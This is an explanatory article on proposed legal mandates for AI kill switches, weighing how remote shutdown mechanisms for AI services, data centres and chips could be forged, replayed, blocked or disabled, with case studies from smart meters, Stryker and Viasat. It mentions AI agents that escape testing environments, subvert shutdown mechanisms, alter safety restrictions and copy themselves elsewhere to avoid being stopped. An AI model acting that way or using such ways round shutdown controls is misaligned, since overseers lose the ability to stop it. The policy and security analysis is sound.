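# Mandated AI kill switches as a security and sabotage risk

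## What is an AI kill switch, and who has proposed requiring one?

An AI kill switch is a function that lets someone disable an AI system, the data centre that runs it or the chips inside that data centre. A shutdown mandate is a legal duty to build in such a function or keep one ready for use. Members of the US Congress, the governor of California and members of Britain's House of Lords all called for kill switches in 2026. The security objection to these proposals is that someone who captures a switch meant for dangerous AI systems could use it to stop useful ones. A criminal might use it to demand a ransom, and a hostile state might use it to cut off the AI on which another country's banks or hospitals rely.

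In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) described chips that a regulator could disable remotely. They also warned that malicious actors, or even AI systems with the wrong goals, could turn the same function against computing infrastructure, causing heavy financial losses and in some cases endangering people. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen made a similar argument against a kill-switch bill then before Congress, and dismissed the rogue-AI scenario behind the bill as science fiction.

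The strength of the objection depends on where the switch is, whether it works remotely and who holds it. The proposals often leave these points open. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complained that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would activate them, what they would do and when using them would be justified.

### Three places for a switch

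The idea of a kill switch comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that refineries and chemical plants have standard emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that one switch can stop every machine in a factory, but that for AI such a switch is still "more of an aspiration than a reality". A large AI service runs as many copies at once, on machines that may belong to several companies, each of which can stop a different part of the service.

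The most familiar place for a switch is the AI service itself. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its model on servers, and customers reach it through a website or through an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. The company controls the switch. Its staff can close one account, cut off a group of users, or end the processes that produce the model's answers, which can take the model away from everyone, including businesses that have built products on it. The servers stay on and the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, stay in storage, so the company can restart the service. This switch has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone else has downloaded or stolen and is running elsewhere.

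A kill switch can also operate one level down, at the data centre, through the electricity supply, the network cables or the software a cloud company uses to rent out its machines. The cloud company or the building's owner controls it, and that is often a different firm from the AI developer. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" in the interview with Hall, since someone can unplug a cable, but he considered doing the same worldwide almost impossible. Cutting the power stops everything on the affected machines, including any work unrelated to AI. Cloud software allows more selective shutdowns. Feldgoise and colleagues note that intervening in the infrastructure can disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data centre, and that broader cuts may disrupt more unrelated work.

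The third place is the chip, where a designer can put the switch in the circuitry or the firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware. Sastry and colleagues sketched a chip with a small extra processor holding a digital licence. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the chip's producer would handle the administration. If the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down. Nitzberg suggested something similar to Hall, a "keep-alive" signal that every data-centre chip would have to receive each minute to keep working.

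The producer, a government or the two together would control a chip-level switch, which would stop any job on the chip, whoever owned the machine. The switch would still work after the chip was sold to a new owner in another country, whereas a cloud company's controls only work on its own network. Since producers sell one design to many customers, a person able to command a whole product line could stop machines that share no building, owner or network.

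Besides these three, Feldgoise and colleagues include the communications network, where an operator can block a single internet address or break the connections between many. Some experts doubt that "switch" is the right word. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described to Hall a set of actions that stop a system, isolate it or safely reduce what it can do. All of them depend on a company having decided beforehand how it will respond.

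### On site or remote, and in whose hands

Only someone in the building can use an on-site switch, so attackers have to get in or recruit a person who works there at each site they target. A remote switch is useful when an incident is moving fast or when the people in the building refuse to act, but an attacker on another continent may also be able to reach it.

Whether a switch is remote is separate from who holds it. AI companies' engineers routinely stop processes on distant servers, so the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system, can hold a remote switch itself. The company that supplied the chip or software controls a vendor-held switch, and a government agency controls a state-held one. In either case, the operator has to trust the outsider's intentions and its ability to keep intruders out of its own computers.

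A government can also have the legal power to order a shutdown without the technical means to carry it out. Under the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that Bambauer and Nguyen attacked, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order an AI company to shut a system down, but the company itself would do it. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal, by contrast, would come directly from "the authorities". If they stopped sending it, the chips would stop without anyone at the data centre having to agree.

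A remote order reaches a device through a management channel, the connection an operator or vendor uses to configure, update or stop devices. An employer's IT department uses one to lock a lost laptop. The device also has to distinguish real orders from forged ones, usually by checking a digital signature, which the sender produces with a secret number called a signing key. Phones, for example, install new system software only if it carries a signature made with the manufacturer's key. The check confirms only that the sender had the key, so a thief who copied it could sign an update that the phones would accept.

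A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or misuse it. A house's attack surface includes its doors, its windows and the neighbour who keeps a spare key. A remote switch adds such points to a chip: the management channel, the signing key, the people who guard the key and the firmware that carries out the order. Sastry and colleagues expected that any technical addition to chips would probably bring some new security risk, which policymakers would have to weigh against the benefit.

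A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls, usually without the user's knowledge. For example, a hotel-room safe has a backdoor if the manager can open it with a second code and nobody tells the guests. A remote switch is not necessarily a backdoor, because the buyer may know about it and it may sit behind the same access controls as the rest of the system. The two terms often appear together in public debate, as they did when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected both kill switches and backdoors in 2025.

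### Who wants a switch, and for what

The most common reason given in 2026 for requiring a kill switch was fear of losing control of an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. CFO Dive quoted Lieu as saying that "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", such as making financial transactions and controlling transport systems. Moran argued in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that AI should keep advancing while humans "keep the capability to control the technology we build". By August the sponsors had a more pressing argument. Lieu pointed out in his *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

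The bill defines "loss of control" fairly broadly, as any case outside structured testing in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The listed examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission and one that subverts its shutdown mechanism. Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had floated mandatory kill switches that week.

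California considered a kill switch next. In September, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and listed an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models among the proposals under consideration. The recommendations followed on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system, according to a CalMatters report that Lost Coast Outpost carried in 2026, *Newsom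 Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*. None of this is law yet, though the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to enact "real shutdown authority".

Vermeer told Hall that a company with a working kill switch may still be reluctant to use it, because shutting a system down disrupts the company's operations and weakens its competitive position. This reluctance is the main reason for giving the state a role in the decision, and it applies even where the technology is simple.

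British politicians disagreed about requiring a kill switch. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported on September 3 that members of the upper house wanted one as a "vital safety net". Eleven days later, Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the government had rejected such calls. That headline ends with "created in the US", which summarizes one argument against a purely national switch. It would do little about systems built in other countries.

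Another motive for requiring a kill switch is to stop people from misusing AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, worried that AI could make it easier to launch powerful cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A narrow switch may be enough to stop misuse. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the company can close the account or block the internet address, and other customers may not notice. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast this with an AI agent that has escaped from its testing environment without its operator noticing. Stopping that agent might take several broader switches at once, and someone would first have to find out where it was running and who could cut it off.

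The other two motives concern chips more than models. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions by moving chips through third countries. This problem has also prompted a US bill called the Chip Security Act. O'Gara and colleagues suggested that if chips could reliably report their location, the authorities could deactivate any found in a forbidden country, and companies could keep selling to the third countries. They also suggested that governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI development could require chips to hold a valid licence before they would run, which would give each side some confidence that the other was complying.

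A kill switch meant to stop smuggled chips or enforce a treaty has to work without the cooperation of whoever has the chip, because a smuggler or a government secretly breaking the treaty will not shut it down on request. The switch therefore has to be inside the chip and controlled by a vendor or a state, often in a different country from the machines it can stop.

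## How does a remote shutdown order work, and where can it be attacked?

Suppose a regulator learns that an AI agent has escaped from its testing environment and is running on 20,000 chips in a data centre abroad. The chips have a remote switch. Someone has to decide on a shutdown, and a computer has to sign the order with the regulator's key. The order then travels to the data centre, where each chip checks it and stops if the check succeeds. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, to cause a shutdown that nobody authorised or to prevent one that the regulator wants.

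Attackers differ in what they can reach. A hacker is an outsider who breaks in over a network, often for money. An insider already has access through a job at the regulator, the chip company or the data centre. A hostile state can hire hackers and recruit insiders. It can also order a company on its territory to cooperate, tamper with equipment on its way to a customer, or keep a stolen key unused for years until a shutdown would do the most damage.

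### From the decision to the shutdown

The people who decide on a shutdown depend on information from others. A hacker could impersonate an official or falsify monitoring data to make it look as if an agent had escaped. An insider with the authority to act alone could order a shutdown without good reason, or hold back a report to delay a needed one. A hostile state could cause a real incident, for example by misusing a model through accounts it controls, to provoke the regulator into stopping a service that a rival state depends on. Cryptography does not prevent this kind of deception, because an order from deceived officials still carries a genuine signature.

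The order is then signed with the regulator's signing key. Each chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so it does no harm if others read it. The signing key must stay secret but be available at short notice, so at least one machine must always be ready to use it. A hacker who breaks into that machine may not need to copy the key, because making the machine sign a false order is enough. An insider whose job includes requesting signatures could do this more easily. A hostile state could try either method, or use its own law to demand the key from a company that stores it in that country.

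If a designer builds the same public key into a whole product line, one stolen signing key can stop every chip in it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that a single cause disables many devices at once. Most hardware faults in a data centre are independent, so when one chip burns out, its neighbours keep running and the operator installs a spare. Spares of the same model don't protect against a stolen key, because the same order would shut them down too.

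The order then goes out over the management channel. Altering it on the way invalidates the signature, but an attacker can still block the order, delay it or keep a copy. A hacker might flood the regulator's servers with traffic so that nothing gets out. An insider at a network company might discard the messages. A state could block them at its border, and in this example the state that hosts the data centre might want to. A private network keeps most outsiders away from the channel, but the network's own staff could still interfere.

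When a shutdown order arrives, the chip has to check that it is new as well as genuine. An order from last year's emergency exercise has a valid signature, so an attacker who kept a copy could send it again. This is called a replay attack, and designers can prevent it with a counter or a clock. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence names the chip it is for and has a higher number than the one before. The chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. If a design uses a clock instead, anyone who can change the time may be able to make an old order look new.

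The chip's firmware usually makes these checks, so anyone who can change the firmware can remove them, or add a shutdown that needs no order at all. A hacker would have to take over the vendor's update system, but a programmer at the vendor may only have to write a few lines of code. Nick Hunn, a critic of Britain's programme to install remotely controlled electricity meters, warned in ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* that a rogue programmer at a metering company could add code that turned off every meter on a chosen date a year later. A hostile state could recruit such a programmer or alter the chips during manufacture.

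Finally, the chip stops, slows down or refuses to start again. A hacker who wants a ransom must be able to restore service, or the victim has no reason to pay. A hostile state at war would probably prefer lasting damage, and might corrupt the firmware so that a genuine restart order failed. An insider at the data centre might instead disable the part of the chip that carries out the shutdown, to keep a forbidden job running.

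### Orders that stop a chip and licences that run out

The chips in this example have a command-based switch. They run until they receive a valid order to stop, so an attacker who wants to shut them down has to forge an order, steal one or trick someone into issuing one.

With a licence-based switch, the regulator instead shuts a chip down by not renewing its permission, as in the scheme that Sastry and colleagues sketched. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a kind of temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts that computation, for instance in clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. They point out that a similar commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips.

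An attacker can stop chips that have a licence-based switch by keeping new licences from arriving, without forging anything. A hacker could lock the issuer's computers with ransomware, an insider could delete the list of approved chips, and a hostile state could cut the connection. Customers' chips would also begin to stop if the issuer went bankrupt or botched a software update.

Most of the attacks on licences that O'Gara and colleagues discuss come from chip owners who want to keep running their chips without permission. They might counterfeit a licence, use one twice, share one among several chips or tamper with the meter. Signatures, counters and chip numbers are sensible defences against the first three, but they don't help an honest owner whose issuer stops issuing licences.

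A licence-based chip is fail-closed, meaning that it stops when it loses contact with its controller for long enough. A simple command-based chip is fail-open, meaning that it keeps running. Building designers make similar choices when they decide that an electrically locked fire exit should open in a power cut and a bank vault should stay shut. A chip can also combine the two designs, obeying stop orders and shutting itself down after a period without contact.

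The damage from an outage depends on how long the licences last. If one million chips have 30-day licences with evenly staggered expiry dates, and the issuer renews each licence on the day it expires, about 33,000 chips need a new licence each day. A three-day outage at the issuer would therefore stop about 100,000 chips, or 10%, and a 30-day outage would stop them all. In general, the share of chips that stop equals the length of the outage divided by the length of the licence, up to 100%.

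Staggering the expiry dates matters because if every licence expired on the first of the month, an outage of a few hours that day could stop all one million chips, while a three-day outage mid-month would stop none.

Longer licences make an outage less harmful, but they also delay a regulator's attempt to stop the chips, because the regulator has to wait for the licences to expire. The following table applies the same arithmetic to four licence lengths.

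| Licence length | Chips stopped by a 3-day outage | Chips stopped by a 30-day outage | Average wait for a legitimate shutdown | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 100% | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 100% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 3% | 33% | 45 days | 90 days |
| 365 days | 1% | 8% | 6 months | 1 year |

The trade-off is hard to escape because a chip receives no renewal whether the issuer is under attack or has decided to refuse one. Renewing early does not remove the trade-off. If chips with 30-day licences fetched new ones whenever 15 days remained, a three-day outage would stop none of them, but a regulator who refused renewals would have to wait at least 15 days for the first chip to stop.

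At the other extreme, Nitzberg's one-minute keep-alive signal would allow a shutdown within about a minute, but a signal failure lasting much longer than that would stop every chip that relied on it. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a licence should be, noting that smaller licences need more frequent renewal, which has both benefits and drawbacks. If licences measured computation instead of days, an outage would stop the busiest chips first.

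A regulator could combine year-long licences with an emergency stop command. The command would allow a fast shutdown, and the long licences would make short outages fairly harmless. However, the command would also bring back the danger of a forged or stolen order.

### Shutting down wrongly and failing to shut down

A kill switch can fail by firing when it should not or by not firing when it should. Measures against one failure often make the other more likely.

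Safeguards against false shutdown orders can also weaken real ones. If chips waited 24 hours before obeying an order, their operators would have time to notice a false one and object, but an escaped AI agent would also have time to copy itself elsewhere. Requiring a second official to approve each order would make a false shutdown harder to arrange, since an attacker would have to compromise two people, but a real shutdown would fail if either official were bribed or unavailable. A restart button in the data centre would let an honest operator reverse a false order, but it would also let a smuggler reverse a real one.

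Measures against tampering involve the same trade-off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip's defences could include destructive responses, such as deactivating the hardware or deleting data, which would deter owners from trying to disable the switch. But a false alarm could destroy a chip in legitimate use, and an attacker might set off the alarm on purpose.

Their proposal to store the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify has a similar drawback. It prevents an owner from substituting a different key and issuing homemade licences, but the issuer could not replace the public key either if a thief copied the matching signing key. Unless the designer had built in a spare key from the start, every chip would accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked.

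Which failure is worse depends on what the switch is for. A switch meant to stop an escaped agent has to work within minutes or hours, so a licence that lasts months is nearly useless for it. A scheme against smuggling can work more slowly, because a smuggled chip that stops after 90 days has lost much of its value to the buyer, and honest owners lose little in a short outage. A government that wanted one mechanism to serve both purposes would have to choose very short licences or add a stop command. Either choice would increase the security risk for every chip, including those it only wanted to keep from smugglers.

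### The off switch in electricity meters

Engineers had a similar argument over household electricity. A smart meter reports how much electricity a home uses, and many also contain a switch that lets the energy company cut off the supply remotely. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, computer scientists at Cambridge, warned that this combination created "a new strategic vulnerability". Britain had 47 million meters due for replacement, according to a post of the same name (2010) on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog.

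The energy companies wanted the switch mainly so that they could move customers who had not paid onto prepayment without the expense of court orders and home visits. An attacker who wanted to black out a country had previously needed to damage power stations, transmission lines or substations, which were becoming better defended. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that an attacker could use the meters instead.

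In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, a country controls tens of millions of electricity meters from one central system. An attacker takes it over and orders every meter to cut the power, then changes the meters' keys so that the electricity company cannot turn them back on. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters by hand. Some people die of cold, some when medical equipment fails and others by electrocution while handling live wires. Replacing the meters takes years. The attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, environmental activists, a criminal demanding a ransom or a disgruntled former employee. Anderson and Fuloria thought that a software bug could do the same without an attacker.

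An attack that remotely shuts off electricity meters could harm more than the homes that lose power. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), a study of countermeasures to such an attack, noted that switching many meters on and off could disturb the power grid's frequency. Large AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, so stopping all their chips at once might also disturb the grid.

AI chips with a shared remote switch would have the same basic weakness as the meters, because a few keys would control many similar devices. Recovery might be harder in one respect, since an electrician can bypass a meter with a cable, whereas a chip-level switch is designed to prevent any bypass. On the other hand, data centres have technical staff on site, and a stopped chip does not in itself leave anyone without heating. The harm depends on what people were using the chip for and whether they have an alternative.

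The obvious remedy was to give every household an emergency "on" switch. Anderson and Fuloria rejected it as a complete answer because some criminals would want the opposite of a blackout. If the switch was insecure, they could turn prepayment meters back into credit meters and steal electricity. Instead, the two researchers discussed several partial remedies:

- The meter could give notice of a move to prepayment and wait perhaps 14 days, so that an attack would become obvious before it cut anyone off. Prepayment meters could also keep a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, which the customer could release with a button.
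- The regulator could keep its key in equipment that normally let energy companies take over only a few thousand meters a day.
- Each meter could contain a backup public key. The matching signing key might stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release it.
- Several organisations could share control, as in nuclear command systems.
- Britain's three main meter makers and six large energy suppliers could keep their systems different. With 18 combinations, one mistake might affect fewer homes.
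- Companies could publish their designs and test plans for outside review, and regulators could make them analyse every way of denying service and how they would recover.

They also suggested raising prices during power shortages instead of imposing compulsory cut-offs. A company could raise a household's price from 15 to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour for two hours, which would encourage it to use less or switch to a battery. An attacker would then have much less opportunity to abuse the off switch.

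All these remedies have gaps. A notice period for prepayment would not cover an order to shed load in a shortage, when the company might need to act immediately. A backup key helps if a hacker steals the main one, but Anderson and Fuloria doubted it would be enough against an activist who had taken a job at the energy company. If one supplier could rescue another's customers by taking over their meters, a thief with the rescuer's key could use the same procedure to spread the attack. Someone also has to guard the last key that the others depend on.

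An attacker could also cut off customers without using the official off command, by setting a tariff so high that a prepayment customer's credit ran out almost at once, or by sending a faulty software update. Anderson and Fuloria noted that an internet provider's technicians can repair 100 broken routers in a few hours, but that the same fault in eight million meters would be catastrophic. A chip maker would likewise have to protect firmware updates and any command that slows a chip down, since an attacker could use either in place of a shutdown order.

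British officials soon took up the issue in Ofgem's *Data Privacy and Security* (2010), a consultation on the metering programme published that July. Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett responded in *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*. They praised officials for recognising the danger of unauthorised disconnection, but warned that the centralised design would be much more vulnerable than a distributed one, and that four pages on security amounted to saying "trust us". They also worried that suppliers, who were already installing meters, might have a few million in homes before anyone had settled the security specifications.

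Accounts of the next few years conflict. Computer Weekly's *Government warned of smart meter security threat back in 2012* relayed a Financial Times report that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had intervened to improve the programme's security. An unnamed official had told the newspaper that every meter used the same encryption key, which would be a common-mode weakness. But the government told MPs that GCHQ had been a partner since the very early design stage, in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted*. According to Pinsent Masons' summary of the MPs' findings, *UK government should endorse security of smart meters, say MPs*, the committee thought the press had stirred up "unwarranted concerns".

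Britain kept the central system and the off switch but added safeguards. NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021), the government's security standard for the meters, requires them to check messages for replay and unauthorised changes, and to verify their firmware. Smart DCC, the company that runs the central network, says in *Britain’s secure smart meter network* that the meters use a closed system separate from the internet. That separation may weaken. ISPreview's *Energy smart meters may soon link via UK home broadband connectivity* (2025) reported plans to connect some meters through customers' broadband, and cautioned that this could expose them to a hostile state's hackers. Ofgem's *Smart meter Guaranteed Standards* (2025) reported that about 66% of meters in British homes and small businesses were smart or advanced, so a successful attack by then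 could have reached a large part of the country.

Recovery could still be slow. Hunn explained in *Smart Meter Update* that meter networks mainly carry small amounts of data from the meters to the companies, not large files in the other direction. Sending corrected firmware to millions of meters could take days or months.

The safeguard closest to what Anderson and Fuloria proposed is a limit on the number of commands. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *Provision of a DCC Alert*, each supplier must set a maximum for every type of critical command, and the DCC sets its own maximum across all suppliers. The DCC holds any commands over a limit in its own systems instead of passing them to the meters. If a supplier exceeds its own limit, it must tell the DCC whether to delete the held commands or send them. The rules also provide for limits on the values inside a command, which might catch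 an absurdly high tariff.

For years, this safeguard did not work if a supplier failed to set a required limit. Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023) show that the system treated the supplier as having no limit and let through any number of critical commands. Since June 2023, a missing limit counts as zero, so the DCC holds even the first command. Suppliers must also number the files in which they submit their limits, which prevents anyone from restoring old limits by resending an old file.

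A similar limit could reduce the damage from a stolen key in a command-based scheme for AI chips. A central relay might pass on enough orders to stop one data centre and hold the rest until someone confirmed them by another route. A real emergency affecting many data centres would then take longer to contain. In a licence-based scheme, limiting stop orders would not protect against an outage, because the chips stop when messages fail to arrive.

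## Have remote shutdown functions and mandated access been turned against users?

Attackers have used remote shutdown functions against users since at least 2010, when a former employee of a Texas car dealership allegedly disabled more than 100 customers' cars. Criminals locked iPhones for ransom in 2014. Hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia disabled satellite modems in 2022, and hackers linked to Iran wiped a medical company's computers in 2026. In 2024, some solar inverters stopped working because their manufacturer's built-in check rejected them. AI chips do not yet have mandatory kill switches, so these older systems are the best guide to how an attacker might use one.

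### Attackers with a working password

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, installed GPS devices in customers' cars that could prevent the engine from starting. It used them to repossess cars when buyers fell behind on their payments, and could also sound the horn to help its agents find a hidden car. In early 2010 customers began to complain that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, reported that police had charged a 20-year-old man dismissed by the dealership with felony breach of computer security, and accused him of using a former colleague's password. The reports date from the week of his arrest, before any verdict.

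The dealership had closed the man's own account when it laid him off, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010). The intruder first looked up specific customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the remote-disabling device and worked through about a tenth of it in alphabetical order. Staff at first suspected mechanical faults, even though someone had been altering customer records since mid-February and had listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 car.

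Drivers missed work, paid for tow trucks and disconnected their batteries. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reported that the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. Limiting each account to a few cars per day would have made the sabotage much smaller, and probably would not have interfered with repossessions at a business with 1,100 such customers.

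The iPhone extortion also relied on stolen passwords, but this time the attacker used a lock meant for the victims' own use. Apple's Find My iPhone feature lets people lock a lost phone by signing in to their Apple account from another device. In May 2014, iPhone owners in Australia, and some in the United States, found that someone using the name "Oleg Pliss" had locked their phones and was demanding money through PayPal. Apple denied that anyone had broken into iCloud. According to The Register's *Russian Interior Ministry cuffs iPhone ransomware suspects* (2014), the Russian authorities' later description of the method supported Apple's account, because the method began with phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people into revealing their passwords.

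Russian police arrested two suspects in Moscow, aged 17 and 23. They confessed, according to ABC News' *Hackers Suspected of Holding Apple Devices Ransom Arrested* (2014), but it was unclear whether they were behind the Australian attacks. The interior ministry had not given the number of victims, according to The Moscow Times' *Police arrest 2 for hacking Apple accounts from Moscow* (2014).

Owners who already had a passcode seemed able to get back into their remotely locked iPhones, according to WGBH's *What to do if your iPhone is hacked and remotely locked* (2014). The others had to restore the factory settings and hope that they had a backup. The passcode let an owner overrule the remote command on the spot, as a restart button would in a data centre.

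The largest attack of this type hit Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment, on March 11, 2026. Like many employers, Stryker used Microsoft Intune, which lets IT departments manage staff laptops and phones remotely and erase any that go missing. An anonymous source told Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site, that the attackers had apparently used Intune to send a wipe command to every connected device. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack when it urged organisations to guard against the misuse of legitimate management software.

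The number of devices wiped is less certain. Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, although Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) put the total at tens of thousands. A source told BleepingComputer, in a report that Fixed Intel reproduced, that the attacker had taken over an administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest privileges and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

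Stryker initially found no malware, but later disclosed in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide. The file could not spread. The Justice Department said Iran's intelligence ministry had used Handala's website to claim credit for an attack that day on a medical technology company. It did not name the company, but the description fits Stryker.

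The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. Some employees who had connected their own phones to the company's systems reported losing everything on them. Stryker's medical products kept working because they ran separately from its internal Microsoft network. The company's factories were fully operational by April 9, according to a regulatory filing reported by MassDevice, but the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results.

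CISA recommended requiring a second administrator to approve any wipe. This would stop an attacker with a single stolen account, but one who could create new administrators might use a new account to approve his own request. The second approver therefore has to be someone the first cannot appoint. A rate limit like the one on Britain's smart meters would also have helped. If BleepingComputer's figure is right, the attacker wiped more than 400 devices a minute. With a cap of 500 a day, the same attack would have taken 160 days, and someone would have noticed it on the first day.

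### Satellite modems on the morning of an invasion

Viasat, an American company, sells satellite broadband in Europe through the KA-SAT network. On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of the network's modems went offline. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

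Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets people reach a private network from outside. They moved through the management network to the section that operators used to run the service, then sent legitimate commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, which left the modems unable to connect. Starting at about 4:15 a.m. UTC, large numbers of modems disappeared from the network over 45 minutes. Most of the active modems in Ukraine stopped working, as did many in the rest of Europe.

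Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' firmware or its normal update process. The security company SentinelOne later analysed AcidRain, a program that wipes modems and routers, and Viasat confirmed that the program was consistent with the attack. The two accounts are compatible if the attackers used management commands to deliver AcidRain.

The modems had no built-in kill switch, and the attackers disabled them with ordinary commands that could write to memory. AI chips also depend on firmware and management software that their vendors update, so an attacker who took over that update system might be able to disable them even without a mandated shutdown function. A mandate could add a good deal to this existing risk, because a ready-made command that works on every chip would save the attacker from writing and testing a wiper for each model.

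Recovery took weeks, even though the damage was reversible. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, and some modems received a repair over the air. A factory reset could restore the others, but the company decided replacing them was quicker, and by March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors. The attackers kept trying to knock customers off the network "for many weeks", according to the summary of Viasat's DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*.

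The damage stayed within one consumer section of the network, which another company, Skylogic, operated for Viasat. The government and mobile customers that Viasat managed directly did not lose service. The equivalent precaution for AI chips would be to give each group of chips its own keys and management system, so that no single intrusion could reach them all.

### A manufacturer's own check

In mid-November 2024, some owners of solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye lost power, with no sign of hacking. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form that household appliances use. The devices displayed a message saying they were not allowed to be used in the United States, Britain or Pakistan, and listed a contact for each country.

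Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. It said each inverter regularly checked whether it was authorised and showed the warning automatically if the check failed. Deye said the check was for safety, because the inverters lacked the certification that its contracts required for sale in the United States.

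BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* gave a different account. It collected reports of inverters that had stopped working in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama, and pointed to a commercial dispute. Deye made inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company with the exclusive right to sell them in the United States, but other sellers had been importing Deye's own brand. One of the blog's readers guessed that Deye had identified unauthorised devices from their serial numbers and sales records and then sent them a shutdown signal. Deye denied this. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households replacements at a reduced price.

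The worst case BornCity recorded came from a reader with a European version of the inverter at a house in Costa Rica, which was not one of the countries in the message. The reader reported going without power or running water for 16 days before Deye supplied an unlocking code. Nobody has confirmed this story, but it shows how an automatic check could leave an owner who had done nothing wrong waiting for a distant company to answer.

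If Deye's explanation is correct, its mechanism worked more like a licence-based switch than a command-based one, though households still lost electricity. A licence scheme for AI chips would face the same difficulty whenever chips legally changed owners, because the issuer would have to distinguish a smuggled chip from, for example, one that a university had bought second-hand. The issuer would also need staff who could correct mistakes within hours.

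### The switches that nobody wrote about

These incidents became known because something went wrong. When a dealership disables the car of a buyer who has stopped paying, or an IT department erases a laptop left on a train, no journalist writes about it. The incidents therefore prove that misuse is possible and show how it happens, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many remote shutdown systems exist and how long each has run without trouble.

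Some successful attacks also go unreported. A state that has stolen a signing key would want to keep the theft secret until a war, and a company that has paid off an extortionist may not want its customers to know.

Even complete records might not show how risky an AI kill switch would be. Suppose researchers followed 100 remote shutdown systems for ten years, or 1,000 system-years, and found no misuse. By a common statistical rule of thumb, they could be 95% confident only that each system's yearly risk was below three in 1,000. A risk that high would add up to about 3% over ten years, which might be tolerable for a car dealership but not for a switch that could stop most of a country's AI chips. The average would also be a poor guide to the risk for AI chips because attackers choose their targets, and few intelligence services would have a reason to disable 1,100 cars in Austin.

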